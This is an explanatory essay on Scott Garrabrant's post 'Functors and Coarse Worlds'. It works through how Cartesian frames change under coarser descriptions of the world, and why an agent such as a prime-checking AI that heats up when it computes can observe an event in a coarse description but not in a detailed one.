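# Garrabrant's "Functors and Coarse Worlds": Cartesian frames at different levels of description

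## What is a Cartesian frame, and why does the description of the world matter to it?

*Functors and Coarse Worlds* is the fifth of twelve posts on Cartesian frames, which are mathematical models of the choices open to an agent. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), published it on 30 October 2020. He shows how to translate a frame between a detailed description of the world and a coarser one, and proves that what an agent can observe depends on which description is used.

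A Cartesian frame is defined over a set W of possible worlds, which are mutually exclusive descriptions of how things might turn out. It consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns one possible world to each pair. The frame is written (A, E, ·), where a · e is the world that results when the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e. If both sets are finite, the frame is a matrix whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the environment's options, and whose entries are possible worlds. In *Cartesian Frames*, a paper for philosophers, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present it as a generalisation of decision theorists' table, which has acts down the side and states of the environment along the top.

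A frame describes only what the agent could do. It takes the agent's options as given, without explaining why the agent has them, and since it need not contain utilities or probabilities, it doesn't predict what the agent will do or recommend what it should do. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in the sequence, Garrabrant adds that the members of A are ways the agent can choose to be, rather than "actions" in the usual sense. A single row can therefore represent a whole policy, such as carrying an umbrella only when it rains. The columns can represent either things the environment might do or the agent's uncertainty about what its own options lead to.

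Mathematicians already studied these objects, which they call Chu spaces, in category theory and in connection with linear logic. Garrabrant kept the mathematics but changed the name because he wanted to interpret the matrices in terms of agency, which raises different questions.

### Two agents and an umbrella

The running example comes from the introduction and from the slides of a talk five days before the post, where Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, set two versions of one small decision side by side. It either rains or is sunny, and the agent either carries an umbrella or does not. That makes four possible worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (none, rain) and ns (none, sun). An agent that must decide without knowing the weather has the frame C₁:

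| C₁ | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| none | nr | ns |

An agent that learns the weather before deciding has two more options, since it can match its umbrella to the weather or do the opposite. Its frame is C₂:

| C₂ | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| none | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if rain | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if sun | nr | us |

A set S of worlds is *ensurable* if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S, so that the agent can guarantee S whatever the environment does. S is *controllable* if one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so that the agent can either ensure S or ensure that S does not happen. In C₁ the agent controls exactly two sets, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, so it decides only whether it has an umbrella. In C₂ it also controls {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, so it can decide whether its umbrella choice fits the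 weather. Neither agent controls {ur, nr}, the set of rainy worlds.

The definition of *observable* takes more care. Garrabrant does not define observation by a sensor or a signal. An agent can observe S if it can make its conduct depend on S in every way: for any two options a₀ and a₁, it must have some option a that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the result lies in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever the result lies outside S. In symbols, for every e in E,

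- if a · e ∈ S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e ∉ S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

Take S to be rain, {ur, nr}, and let a₀ be "umbrella" and a₁ be "none". To observe rain, the agent needs a row with ur under rain and ns under sun. C₁ has no such row, so the agent cannot observe rain in C₁. C₂ has one, "umbrella only if rain". C₂ also contains every other combination of one entry from the rain column and one from the sun column, so the required row exists for any two options, and rain is observable in C₂.

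Observability is a demanding standard, because removing a single policy can break it. Suppose the agent of C₂ would never carry an umbrella only in the sun, so we remove that row. Let a₀ be "none" and a₁ be "umbrella". For rain to be observable, the agent would need the row nr, us, which is the one we removed. Rain is therefore no longer observable, even though the agent can still choose to carry its umbrella exactly when it rains.

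An agent with nothing to decide also meets the standard very easily. Garrabrant's introduction includes a bystander whose matrix has one row and four columns, one for each world. Because the bystander has only one option, a₀, a₁ and a are all the same, so it observes every set of worlds but controls none. If the matrix instead has four rows and one column, the agent can pick any world but observes only the trivial sets (the empty set and W itself). A third case adds to C₂ a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent's birth, with the same world m in all four rows. The agent then counts as observing the meteor, because all its options agree there, and it loses all its controllable sets, because no row avoids m.

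Garrabrant's definition oddly implies that a powerless bystander observes everything. He answers that in a theory built from choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. The definition is reasonable for his purpose, but it is narrower than the everyday meaning of "observe", and the main result of the fifth post applies only to observation in his sense.

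### Why no agent observes what it controls

If S is observable, every column of the matrix lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose instead that some column e is mixed, so that a₀ · e is outside S and a₁ · e is inside S for some options a₀ and a₁. By the definition of observability, there is an option a that gives the same result as a₀ whenever its result is in S, and the same result as a₁ whenever it is not. If a · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is not in S. If a · e is not in S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

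An agent that could both affect whether S holds and condition on S could adopt the policy of making S false if it is true and true if it is false. The lemma rules this out, but it gives only a necessary condition for observing S. In C₁, the rain column lies wholly inside the set of rainy worlds and the sun column wholly outside it, yet the agent cannot observe rain because it has no rows in which its action depends on the weather. C₂ has those rows, so the agent can respond to the weather there, although the environment determines the weather in both frames.

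The lemma implies that in a frame with at least one column, no set is both observable and controllable. If S were controllable, one row would lie inside S and another outside it, and every column crosses both rows, so every column would be mixed. The frame needs at least one column because without any, the definitions hold vacuously and the theorem fails. Garrabrant saw a hint of time in this result, since the facts an agent can observe must in some sense come before the facts it controls, although the matrix itself does not represent time.

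### Maps between frames

To compare frames, Garrabrant uses *morphisms*. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

The function g maps the options of C's agent to options of D's agent, while h maps D's environments to C's. They run in opposite directions because a morphism puts C's agent into D's situation. When the agent picks a, g translates it into an option that exists in D. For each possible environment f in D, h gives an environment that the agent could have faced in C. The equation requires a and h(f) to produce the same world in C as g(a) and f produce in D.

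Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who chooses a road. The entries are numbers for how much she likes each outcome, which serve here as the "worlds":

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before she discovered the country road, her frame was the same matrix without its last row. There is a morphism from the smaller frame to the larger in which g sends each of the two old roads to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself. A morphism from C to D is usually read as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second post, concedes that this reading conflates two kinds of strength, having more options and facing fewer obstacles. In one of its examples, the agent and environment can reach a second outcome only if both choose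 it, and otherwise get the default. Morphisms run in both directions between that frame and one in which the default is the only world, even though the two situations are different.

Frames and morphisms together form a *category*, which is a collection of objects with arrows between them, where arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. Chu(W) is the category whose objects are all the frames over W and whose arrows are their morphisms. A one-row frame shows what composition is good for:

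| | ur | us |
|---|---|---|
| only option | ur | us |

The agent in the one-row frame has only one option, but the world is guaranteed to be ur or us. One morphism goes from this frame to C₁ and sends the only option to "umbrella". Another goes from C₁ to C₂ and sends each option to the option of the same name. Their composition is a morphism from the one-row frame to C₂. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the fourth post, proved that S is ensurable in a frame exactly when there is a morphism into it from the one-row frame whose entries are the members of S. Every set ensurable in C₁ is therefore ensurable in C₂, and the same holds for any morphism. Morphisms do not always preserve observability, however. Every set, including rain, is observable in the one-row frame, but rain is not observable in C₁. Ensuring S requires only one row whose entries are all in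 S, and a morphism sends that row to another such row. Observing S requires a condition to hold for every pair of rows, so it can fail when the target frame has additional rows.

A *functor* is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and keeps identities and composition intact. Transposing a matrix is an example. Applied to C₁, it gives a frame in which the weather is the agent and the person with the umbrella is the environment:

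| C₁ transposed | umbrella | none |
|---|---|---|
| rain | ur | nr |
| sun | us | ns |

The pair (g, h) becomes (h, g), which reverses the direction of each morphism, so strictly speaking the functor goes from Chu(W) to the same category with all its arrows reversed. The functors in the fifth post connect frames over different sets of worlds, for instance by replacing each detailed world with a coarser one.

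The last notion that the post relies on is an equivalence. Suppose the agent of C₁ may also hum while it walks without an umbrella, and that the four worlds make no distinction between humming and silence:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| none | nr | ns |
| none, humming | nr | ns |

The last two rows are identical. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if removing all duplicate rows and columns makes them the same, apart from the names of their rows and columns. This frame is therefore equivalent to C₁. Garrabrant showed that equivalent frames have the same ensurable, controllable and observable sets, so giving humming its own row does not change what the agent can ensure, control or observe.

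If W contained separate worlds for humming and for silence, the two rows would no longer match. The agent would have three distinct options instead of two, and it would also control whether it hums, even though the agent itself had not changed. How many options an agent has, and which facts it can control, are relative to the distinctions that someone chose to draw in W.

### Garrabrant's reason for wanting several descriptions

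In the standard model of an agent, which Garrabrant calls the cybernetic model, an agent and an environment exchange actions and observations step by step. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects to such models for two reasons. First, they take the split between agent and environment for granted and fix in advance how inputs and outputs pass between the two, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Second, they assume one division of the world into variables and offer no way to switch to another division or level of detail.

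Frames still separate an agent from an environment, but the same set of worlds allows many such separations, and inputs, outputs and time are no longer built in. Garrabrant wanted to derive them from the agent's freedom to choose, the ways its options correspond to histories of the world, and a notion of when two histories count as the same in some coarse model. This last notion makes the level of description part of the foundations. If control and observation are facts about the pattern of a matrix, anyone can redraw the matrix in coarser terms and recompute both.

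Garrabrant hoped this would separate the features of agency that survive a change of description from those that depend heavily on how one divides up the world. The first four posts could not make that separation because each used a single W throughout. At the end of the fourth, he described the kind of pair of Ws he had in mind next: the set of all microphysical states of a room, and the much smaller set of arrangements of the objects in it.

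## How does a frame change when its worlds are described in less detail?

A coarse description of a situation groups together worlds that a detailed description distinguishes. Let W be the set of detailed worlds, V the set of coarse worlds, and p a function that sends each world in W to a world in V. In Garrabrant's example of the room, p takes a state of all the particles and returns the arrangement of objects they make up. Many states map to the same arrangement, and every arrangement comes from at least one state. When every world in V comes from at least one world in W, p is *surjective*, and Garrabrant calls V a coarse version of W and W a refined version of V.

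Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild picture W as a plane on which each point is a world. Boundaries divide the plane into neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood becomes a single world in V. A proposition that is true at every point of a neighbourhood is true in the corresponding coarse world. If it is true at some points and false at others, the coarse world does not specify whether it is true. In their example, the worlds in V specify whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, but not whether her socks are red or yellow.

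Given a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W, the coarse frame p°(C) is (A, E, •), where

a • e = p(a · e).

The agent and the environment each keep their own options, but p(w) replaces each entry w in the matrix. Garrabrant had already used this operation in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, where p could be a pair of utility functions. Each cell then contains a pair of utilities, as in the table of a two-player game.

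*Functors and Coarse Worlds* extends p° to morphisms, and this makes it a functor from Chu(W) to Chu(V). It sends a morphism (g, h) to the same pair of functions (g, h). To see that the pair is still a morphism, take the equation that it satisfies as a morphism from C to D = (B, F, ⋆),

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f,

and apply p to both sides:

p(a · h(f)) = p(g(a) ⋆ f).

The left side is now the entry of p°(C) in row a and column h(f), and the right side is the entry of p°(D) in row g(a) and column f. These entries are equal for every a and f, as the definition of a morphism requires. Identities and composition depend only on the functions g and h, which p° does not change, so p° preserves both.

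### Snacks and private thoughts

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild work through a frame in which an agent gets an apple, an orange or some chocolate. The agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't, and the environment settles what is in stock:

| | oranges | apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
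| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two rows or columns are the same. The coarse description records only how much the agent enjoys its snack. Either fruit is worth 2 and chocolate is worth 3, so p(apple) = p(orange) = 2 and p(chocolate) = 3. Applying p° gives

| | oranges | apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
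| don't ask | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns are now identical, and so are the last two. Removing the duplicates leaves a matrix with two rows and two columns:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The functor itself deletes nothing. It makes some columns equal, and biextensional equivalence then allows us to drop the copies.

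In the post's own example, the missing detail is inside the agent. The agent thinks about green or red, and it also decides whether to stay at home or go for a walk, where there may be bears. The detailed description includes the thought, so there are eight worlds. The letters below stand for green or red (G, R), home or walk (H, W), and safe or bears (S, B):

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| green, home | GHS | GHB |
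| green, walk | GWS | GWB |
| red, home | RHS | RHB |
| red, walk | RWS | RWB |

Let p delete the first letter. The third row then matches the first, and the fourth matches the second. Removing the duplicate rows leaves the agent with two options, staying at home and walking. In the snack frame, the coarse description merged states of the environment instead.

### What the coarse frame keeps

Equivalent frames stay equivalent under p°, because two rows with the same entries still have the same entries after p acts on them. Frames that are not equivalent can also become equivalent. For example, removing the two columns that involve apples from the snack frame leaves two distinct columns where the original had four, so the two frames are not equivalent over W. They are equivalent over V, since both reduce to the last of the snack matrices above.

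New morphisms can appear for the same reason. Suppose one frame has a single cell containing "apple" and another has a single cell containing "orange". Over W, no morphism exists between them, because a morphism would require the two worlds to be equal. Over V, both cells contain 2, so a morphism exists in each direction. Comparing the strength of two agents can therefore give a different result in the coarse description.

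The functor also preserves the operations from the second post in the sequence. In the *sum* of two frames, the agent chooses which of the two agents to be. In the *product*, the agent picks an option for each frame and the environment chooses which frame to play. The *dual* is the transposed matrix. These operations only rearrange or copy entries, whatever those entries are, so applying p before or after them gives the same result. For example, the umbrella frame C₂, whose agent learns the weather, is a product of two frames. One has only a rain column, with entries ur and nr, and the other has only a sun column, with entries us and ns. If p forgets the weather, each factor becomes a column with entries u and n. The product of these two columns has the four rows uu, un, nu and nn, and it equals p°(C₂).

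Three trivial frames also map to their counterparts over V, because they have no entries to change. They are 0 (no options for the agent and one for the environment), ⊤ (one option for the agent and none for the environment) and null (no options for either).

The post claims this only for the additive operations, and the claim fails for at least one other, the *tensor*. The tensor of C and D represents two agents working as a team. According to the reference list *cartesian frames definitions*, its columns are the morphisms from C to the transpose of D. If C is the single cell "apple" and D the single cell "orange", there are no such morphisms, so the tensor has one row and no columns, and applying p° to it doesn't add any. If we coarsen C and D first, both become the single cell 2, one morphism exists, and the tensor has one column. The results differ because the coarse description omits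 the difference between apple and orange, which made the detailed frames incompatible.

p° is defined even when the function p is not surjective. For example, if S is a subset of W, the function that sends each member of S to itself in W turns frames over S into frames over W. Garrabrant uses this to rebuild the one-row frame whose entries are the members of S, which he used earlier to define what an agent can ensure.

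### What the agent controls in both descriptions

Suppose S is a set of detailed worlds and T a set of coarse worlds, such that w is in S if and only if p(w) is in T. Then S is ensurable in C if and only if T is ensurable in p°(C), and the same holds for controllability. This is because an entry a · e lies in S exactly when p(a · e) lies in T, so a row lies wholly inside S exactly when the same row of the coarse matrix lies wholly inside T. The same is true of rows wholly outside S and T.

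In the snack frame, let S be {apple, orange} and T be {2}. The agent can ensure S by not asking for chocolate, and this also ensures T because the corresponding coarse row contains only 2s. The agent cannot prevent S, because when only oranges are in stock it gets an orange whatever it does. It cannot prevent T either, because every row of the coarse frame has a 2 in the "oranges" column. S and T are therefore both ensurable but not controllable. In the frame with the bears, staying at home is controllable in both descriptions.

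The agent in that frame also controls whether it thinks about green, because two of its rows contain only green worlds and the other two contain only red ones. Each coarse world comes from one green world and one red one, so no set of coarse worlds exactly matches the set of green worlds. The agent still has this ability, but the coarse description can't express it. Of the 256 sets of detailed worlds in this example, only 16 exactly match a set of coarse worlds.

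For a set without an exact match, Garrabrant has a weaker result. If S is ensurable in C, then the set of coarse worlds that p assigns to the members of S is ensurable in p°(C). For the green worlds, this shows only that the agent can ensure all of V, which is trivial. The converse is false, since the agent of the snack frame can ensure a snack worth 2, the coarse value of an orange, but cannot ensure that it gets an orange.

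The exact result partly answers an old question in decision theory, Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, which Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild cite. If an act is best in a simplified description of a decision, what guarantees that it is also best in a fuller one? For anything the coarse frame can describe, it correctly shows whether the agent can bring it about, but the act that looks best there may not be best in the fuller frame. Suppose the agent likes apples more than chocolate and chocolate more than oranges, and p still sends both fruits to one coarse world. The agent should ask for chocolate when the alternative is an orange but not when it is an apple. The coarse frame merges those two situations, so the agent cannot weigh them against each other there. In the original example the problem doesn't arise, because p was defined by how much the agent enjoys each snack and so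 never merges snacks that the agent values differently.

Observability has no such two-way result, because the agent may be able to observe a set in the coarse description but not the set that exactly matches it in the detailed one.

### Putting both descriptions in one model

C is a frame over W and p°(C) is a frame over V, so they belong to different categories and there is no morphism between them. They are related instead by the functor p°, which maps the category of frames over W to the category of frames over V.

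A formalism called *generalised models* puts them in the same category. It represents a frame as a set of triples (a, e, w) with a probability Q for each, where Q is zero exactly when a · e is not w. To coarsen the model, one adds up the probabilities of the detailed worlds that p merges:

Q(a, e, v) = Σ Q(a, e, w), taken over all w with p(w) = v.

If each of the eight possible triples in the frame with the bears has probability 1/8, then each of the four coarse worlds has probability 1/4. The detailed and coarse versions of the frame are both objects in the larger category, and p gives an arrow between them.

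Garrabrant's later *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) uses a single set and represents a variable as a partition of it, a division into parts that do not overlap. The neighbourhoods into which p divides W form such a partition. One partition is finer than another if any two elements that share a part in the first also share a part in the second. A *factored set* is a set with a chosen group of partitions, called its factors, such that picking one part from each factor always singles out exactly one element.

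A model with two factors is "in effect a Cartesian frame", except that it does not record which factor is the agent. In the umbrella frame C₁, the factors are the umbrella choice and the weather, which together pick out a cell of the matrix. Garrabrant defines the *history* of a variable as the smallest set of factors that determines it. The full outcome, such as "umbrella, rain", has both factors in its history. Whether it rains is a coarser variable, and its history contains only the weather. One variable is earlier than another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so whether it rains is earlier than the full outcome. A coarser version of a variable cannot be later than the original, because whatever determines the finer one also determines the coarser one.

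Garrabrant judged that frames mostly fail to provide such a notion of time. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview with Filan, he explained why he wanted one theory to cover both levels of description and time. A player's model of how a game will go influences the next move, which influences how the game goes, so a diagram of the causes looks like a loop. If the model is a coarse version of the actual result, it can come before the move while the detailed result comes after it. Filan objected that the player's guess may be wrong, in which case it is not a function of the result. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that a simplified model of the situation can still treat the guess and the result as exactly related. The solution is therefore limited to cases where that approximation is good enough.

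Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, developed the approach as an alternative to causal graphs, which represent variables as nodes and causes as arrows. They show why graphs cannot always represent several levels of description at once. Let X be a list of detailed quantities, Y their average, and Z the average plus some independent noise. Learning X adds nothing about Z once we know Y, and learning Y adds nothing once we know X, because X already fixes Y. The rules for reading independence from a graph would then make Z independent of X and Y together, which is false, so no graph can represent exactly the independences among these three variables. Factored spaces can handle such cases. They call two variables structurally independent if their histories share no factors, and prove that this holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent under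 every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The theorem covers both coarse and detailed variables, so one can ask how the temperature of a gas relates to the energy of a single particle without switching models.

Research on causal abstraction is closer to the approach of the fifth post, since it gives each level its own model and relates the models by a map. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats each causal model as a functor. It requires a family of functions from detailed values to coarse ones, such that running the detailed mechanism and then coarsening its result gives the same answer as coarsening the inputs and then running the coarse mechanism. Some choices of coarse variables fail this test. Garrabrant's p° needs no such test, because it coarsens only the outcomes and leaves the agent's and the environment's options unchanged. Merging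 the "oranges" column of the snack frame with "oranges and chocolate" would require one entry in the row "ask for chocolate" to stand for both an orange and chocolate. p° never requires such a merger, since columns become duplicates only when all their entries agree.

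## Why can an agent observe something in a coarse description but not in a detailed one?

When a coarse description and a detailed one can both express an event exactly, an agent has the same control over the event in both. If the agent can observe the event in the detailed description, it can also observe it in the coarse one, but it may be able to observe some events only in the coarse one.

As before, let S be a set of detailed worlds and T the set of coarse worlds that matches S exactly under p. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves that if S is observable in a frame C, then T is observable in p°(C).

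For the proof, take any two options a₀ and a₁. Because S is observable in C, the agent has an option a that matches a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. That option also works in the coarse frame:

- if p(a · e) ∈ T, then a · e ∈ S, so a · e = a₀ · e, and therefore p(a · e) = p(a₀ · e);
- if p(a · e) ∉ T, then a · e ∉ S, so a · e = a₁ · e, and therefore p(a · e) = p(a₁ · e).

The argument does not work in reverse. If T is observable in the coarse frame, the agent has an option a with p(a · e) = p(a₀ · e) whenever the coarse result lies in T. To observe S in the detailed frame, the agent would need a · e = a₀ · e. The first equation doesn't imply the second, because p can send two different worlds to the same coarse world.

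The theorem requires S and T to match exactly, unlike the weaker result on ensurability. An agent that ensures a set also ensures every set containing it, but this isn't always true of observing. For example, the umbrella agent of C₂ observes rain, {ur, nr}, but not {ur, nr, us}, because the sun column has one entry inside the larger set and one outside it.

Sometimes no set of coarse worlds matches an event in the detailed description. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the sequence for the Alignment Newsletter, gives an example in which the atmosphere is an agent that either traps sunlight or doesn't, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The coarse world is hot if both happen, neutral if exactly one does and cool if neither does. The neutral world covers one case with melting and one without, so no set of coarse worlds matches "the ice sheets melt". One therefore cannot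 ask, in the coarse description, whether the atmosphere observes the melting.

### The AI that heats up when it computes

In Garrabrant's counterexample to the converse, an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Computing the answer takes a lot of energy and makes the AI hot. The AI can instead give a fixed answer and either stay cold or deliberately waste energy to become hot. Each world is labeled with three letters: P or N for a prime or nonprime number, A or I for an accurate or inaccurate answer, and H or C for hot or cold.

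| detailed frame | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| say "prime", stay cold | PAC | NIC |
| say "not prime", stay cold | PIC | NAC |
| say "prime", waste energy | PAH | NIH |
| say "not prime", waste energy | PIH | NAH |

Let S be the set of four worlds in which the number is prime. Let a₀ be saying "prime" and staying cold, and let a₁ be saying "not prime" and staying cold. To observe S, the AI needs a row with PAC under "prime" and NAC under "not prime", so it must answer correctly in both cases without heating up. No such row exists. The first row comes closest, but its entries are PAH and NAH because the AI has to compute to answer correctly. The AI therefore cannot observe whether the number is prime.

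Now let p delete the third letter, so that the worlds describe only the number and the answer:

| coarse frame | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PA | NA |
| compute, answer incorrectly | PI | NI |
| say "prime", stay cold | PA | NI |
| say "not prime", stay cold | PI | NA |
| say "prime", waste energy | PA | NI |
| say "not prime", waste energy | PI | NA |

The last two rows repeat the two above them. The four distinct rows cover every way to combine an entry from the first column with an entry from the second, so the AI has the row it needs for any a₀ and a₁ and can observe whether the number is prime. For the two cold answers, the row it needs is now the first one, (PA, NA).

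The detailed frame is missing ten of the rows the AI would need to observe primality. An equivalent definition of observability in *cartesian frames definitions* splits the matrix into the columns inside S and the columns outside it, and lets the agent choose a row separately for each part. S is observable exactly when the resulting frame is equivalent to the original. In the detailed frame, each column has four different entries, so separate choices would give sixteen rows, but the AI has only six. Two of the missing rows are cold in both columns. The other eight are hot for one kind of number and cold for the other, such as (PAH, NAC). Even an AI that could compute without heating up could not observe primality in this description unless it could also make its temperature depend on the number in every way. In the coarse frame, each column has two different entries and the AI has all four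 combinations, so it can observe primality.

In both descriptions, the AI can guarantee an accurate answer by computing it. In the detailed description, it cannot guarantee one while staying cold, and the coarse description cannot express that limit.

Garrabrant concludes that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the event. To observe an event S, an agent needs the policy "do a₀ if S, otherwise a₁" to be indistinguishable from always doing a₀ in the worlds inside S, and from always doing a₁ in the worlds outside it. Which policies are indistinguishable depends on the details that the worlds record. The coarse worlds leave out what differs inside the AI between working out that a number is prime and merely saying so.

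We would ordinarily say that an AI that computes whether a number is prime has found out whether it is prime, no matter how hot the computer gets. The coarse frame agrees with this usage, unlike the detailed one.

### Which details make the difference

Recording heat in the worlds does not by itself prevent the AI from observing primality. Suppose we remove two of the AI's options, the cold rows, from the detailed frame. The four rows that remain contain every combination of PAH or PIH with NAH or NIH, so the AI can now observe primality. A fixed answer now heats the AI as much as computing does, so the temperature is no longer different between the two.

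The counterexample works without the two wasteful rows, because the coarse frame still has its four distinct rows and the detailed frame still lacks (PAC, NAC).

Forgetting a detail helps only if it is the right one. Suppose the coarse description keeps the temperature and drops the accuracy of the answer. The six rows then reduce to two:

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| hot | PH | NH |
| cold | PC | NC |

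This has the same pattern as C₁, whose agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. The AI cannot be hot for primes and cold for other numbers, so it does not observe primality. If we drop the temperature instead, we get the pattern of C₂, whose agent knows the weather, and the AI does observe primality. Neither coarse description is a refinement of the other.

A coarse description can add an observation only if p merges worlds within a single column. The proof of the converse failed only because p(a · e) = p(a₀ · e) does not imply a · e = a₀ · e. Both of those worlds are in column e, so if p keeps the different worlds of each column apart, the implication holds and observability carries over in both directions. This is always the case when p merges no two worlds that occur in the frame. It is also the case if the detailed umbrella worlds have separate columns for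 light rain and heavy rain, and p merges only the two kinds of rain. The merged worlds are then in different columns, so an agent that could not observe rain before still cannot observe it. In the prime example, however, p merges PAH with PAC, which are both in the "prime" column.

Some observations that a coarse description adds are trivial. The agent of C₁ cannot observe rain, but if the coarse worlds record only the weather, both of its rows become "rain, sun", and it counts as observing rain because all its options are now the same. It no longer has any effect on the outcome, and it can "carry an umbrella only if it rains" only in the sense that the coarse worlds don't record whether it carries one. In the coarse prime frame, by contrast, the AI can still choose between two results in each column, and it controls whether its answer is accurate.

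An event that the agent can affect stays unobservable in every coarse description that still expresses it, even if the agent does not control the event. If a column of the detailed frame contains a world in S and a world outside it, the same column of the coarse frame contains a world in T and a world outside it. T is then unobservable, by the lemma that an observable event has no mixed columns. In the snack frame, the agent cannot prevent itself from getting fruit, but when oranges and chocolate are both in stock, its request decides which it gets. No coarsening that distinguishes fruit from chocolate therefore lets the agent observe whether it gets fruit.

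If the environment settles S, some coarse description makes S observable. The simplest has just two worlds, one for S and one for not-S. Every row then has the same entries, so the agent observes S only trivially. S may still be unobservable in a given frame, even though the environment settles it.

At the opposite extreme, suppose each world records which option the agent took. To follow "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁", the agent would have to take a₀ in some worlds and a₁ in others, but a row stands for a single option. So an agent with at least two options can observe only events that are certain or impossible in its frame. In one of Rohin Shah's illustrations, a neural network observes its inputs because its parameters could make its outputs depend on them in any way. This works if the worlds record only inputs and outputs. If they also record the parameters, the network observes nothing about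 its inputs, since it cannot have one set of parameters for some inputs and a different set for others.

### Coarse observation and learning over time

Garrabrant felt that an observation gained by coarsening resembles one gained by learning something at a particular time, and he thought a single definition might cover both. He represents the passage of time by *externalising* a choice, or moving it from the agent to the environment. Rohin Shah explains this with a chess game in which Alice plays white and each of her options is a strategy for the whole game. She cannot observe Bob's first move in this frame, because her own first move cannot depend on it. If we externalise her first move, the remaining agent makes only her later decisions, and it can observe Bob's first move.

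The same operation works on the prime example. Suppose the AI first decides whether to say "prime" and stay cold, say "not prime" and stay cold, or heat up, and we externalise that decision. The remaining agent chooses only what to do if the AI heats up:

| | heat up, prime | heat up, not prime | cold "prime", prime | cold "prime", not prime | cold "not prime", prime | cold "not prime", not prime |
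|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH | PAC | NIC | PIC | NAC |
| compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH | PAC | NIC | PIC | NAC |
| say "prime", waste energy | PAH | NIH | PAC | NIC | PIC | NAC |
| say "not prime", waste energy | PIH | NAH | PAC | NIC | PIC | NAC |

The first two columns contain all four combinations, and the other four columns are the same in every row. This agent observes primality even though the worlds still include the temperature. Externalising an earlier choice can therefore make primality observable, as forgetting the temperature does, which gives Garrabrant's suggestion some support.

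The two operations nevertheless produce different frames. A reply to Garrabrant on 22 February 2021 argued that no externalising of the prime frame gives a frame equivalent to the coarse one. To compare them over a single set of worlds, the reply lets p change every C to an H instead of deleting the third letter. The coarse frame then contains only four worlds, all of them hot. The original contains all eight, and externalising preserves them because it changes who makes a choice without removing any possible results. Equivalent frames contain the same worlds, so no externalising of the original can give a frame equivalent to the coarse one. The reply presented this only as "suggestive of a negative result". The argument rules out treating this coarsening as externalising, but a broader definition could still include both.

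Coarsening and externalising also affect control differently. In the coarse frame, the AI can still guarantee an accurate answer. In the externalised frame it cannot, because the environment may already have settled on a cold answer that is wrong. The AI controls nothing in the externalised frame, because the four cold worlds appear in every row. Any set it can ensure must therefore contain those worlds, so no row avoids that set. In this model, an agent that moves through time loses control and gains observations, whereas coarsening adds observations without changing the agent's control over any event that the coarse description can still express.

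### A broader claim about frames

In reinforcement learning, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one cannot determine whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame. They require an agent to have a boundary, originate its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. A reference frame is a set of choices that makes it possible to check those conditions: where the boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For example, one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having the goal of doing so. Ruling that goal out requires a principle that the thermostat's behaviour does not supply.

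Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild treat a frame as only one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment. In the prime example, both descriptions have the same division and the same options on each side. Only the entries of the matrix change, so observability here depends on the choice of W.

The closest counterpart in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* is the choice of which changes count as adaptation. Abel and colleagues consider a policy that assigns an action to each input. The policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but it can also be seen as a fixed function that always gives the same action for the same input. Similarly, the AI that computes its answers gives different answers for different numbers but follows the same rule each time.

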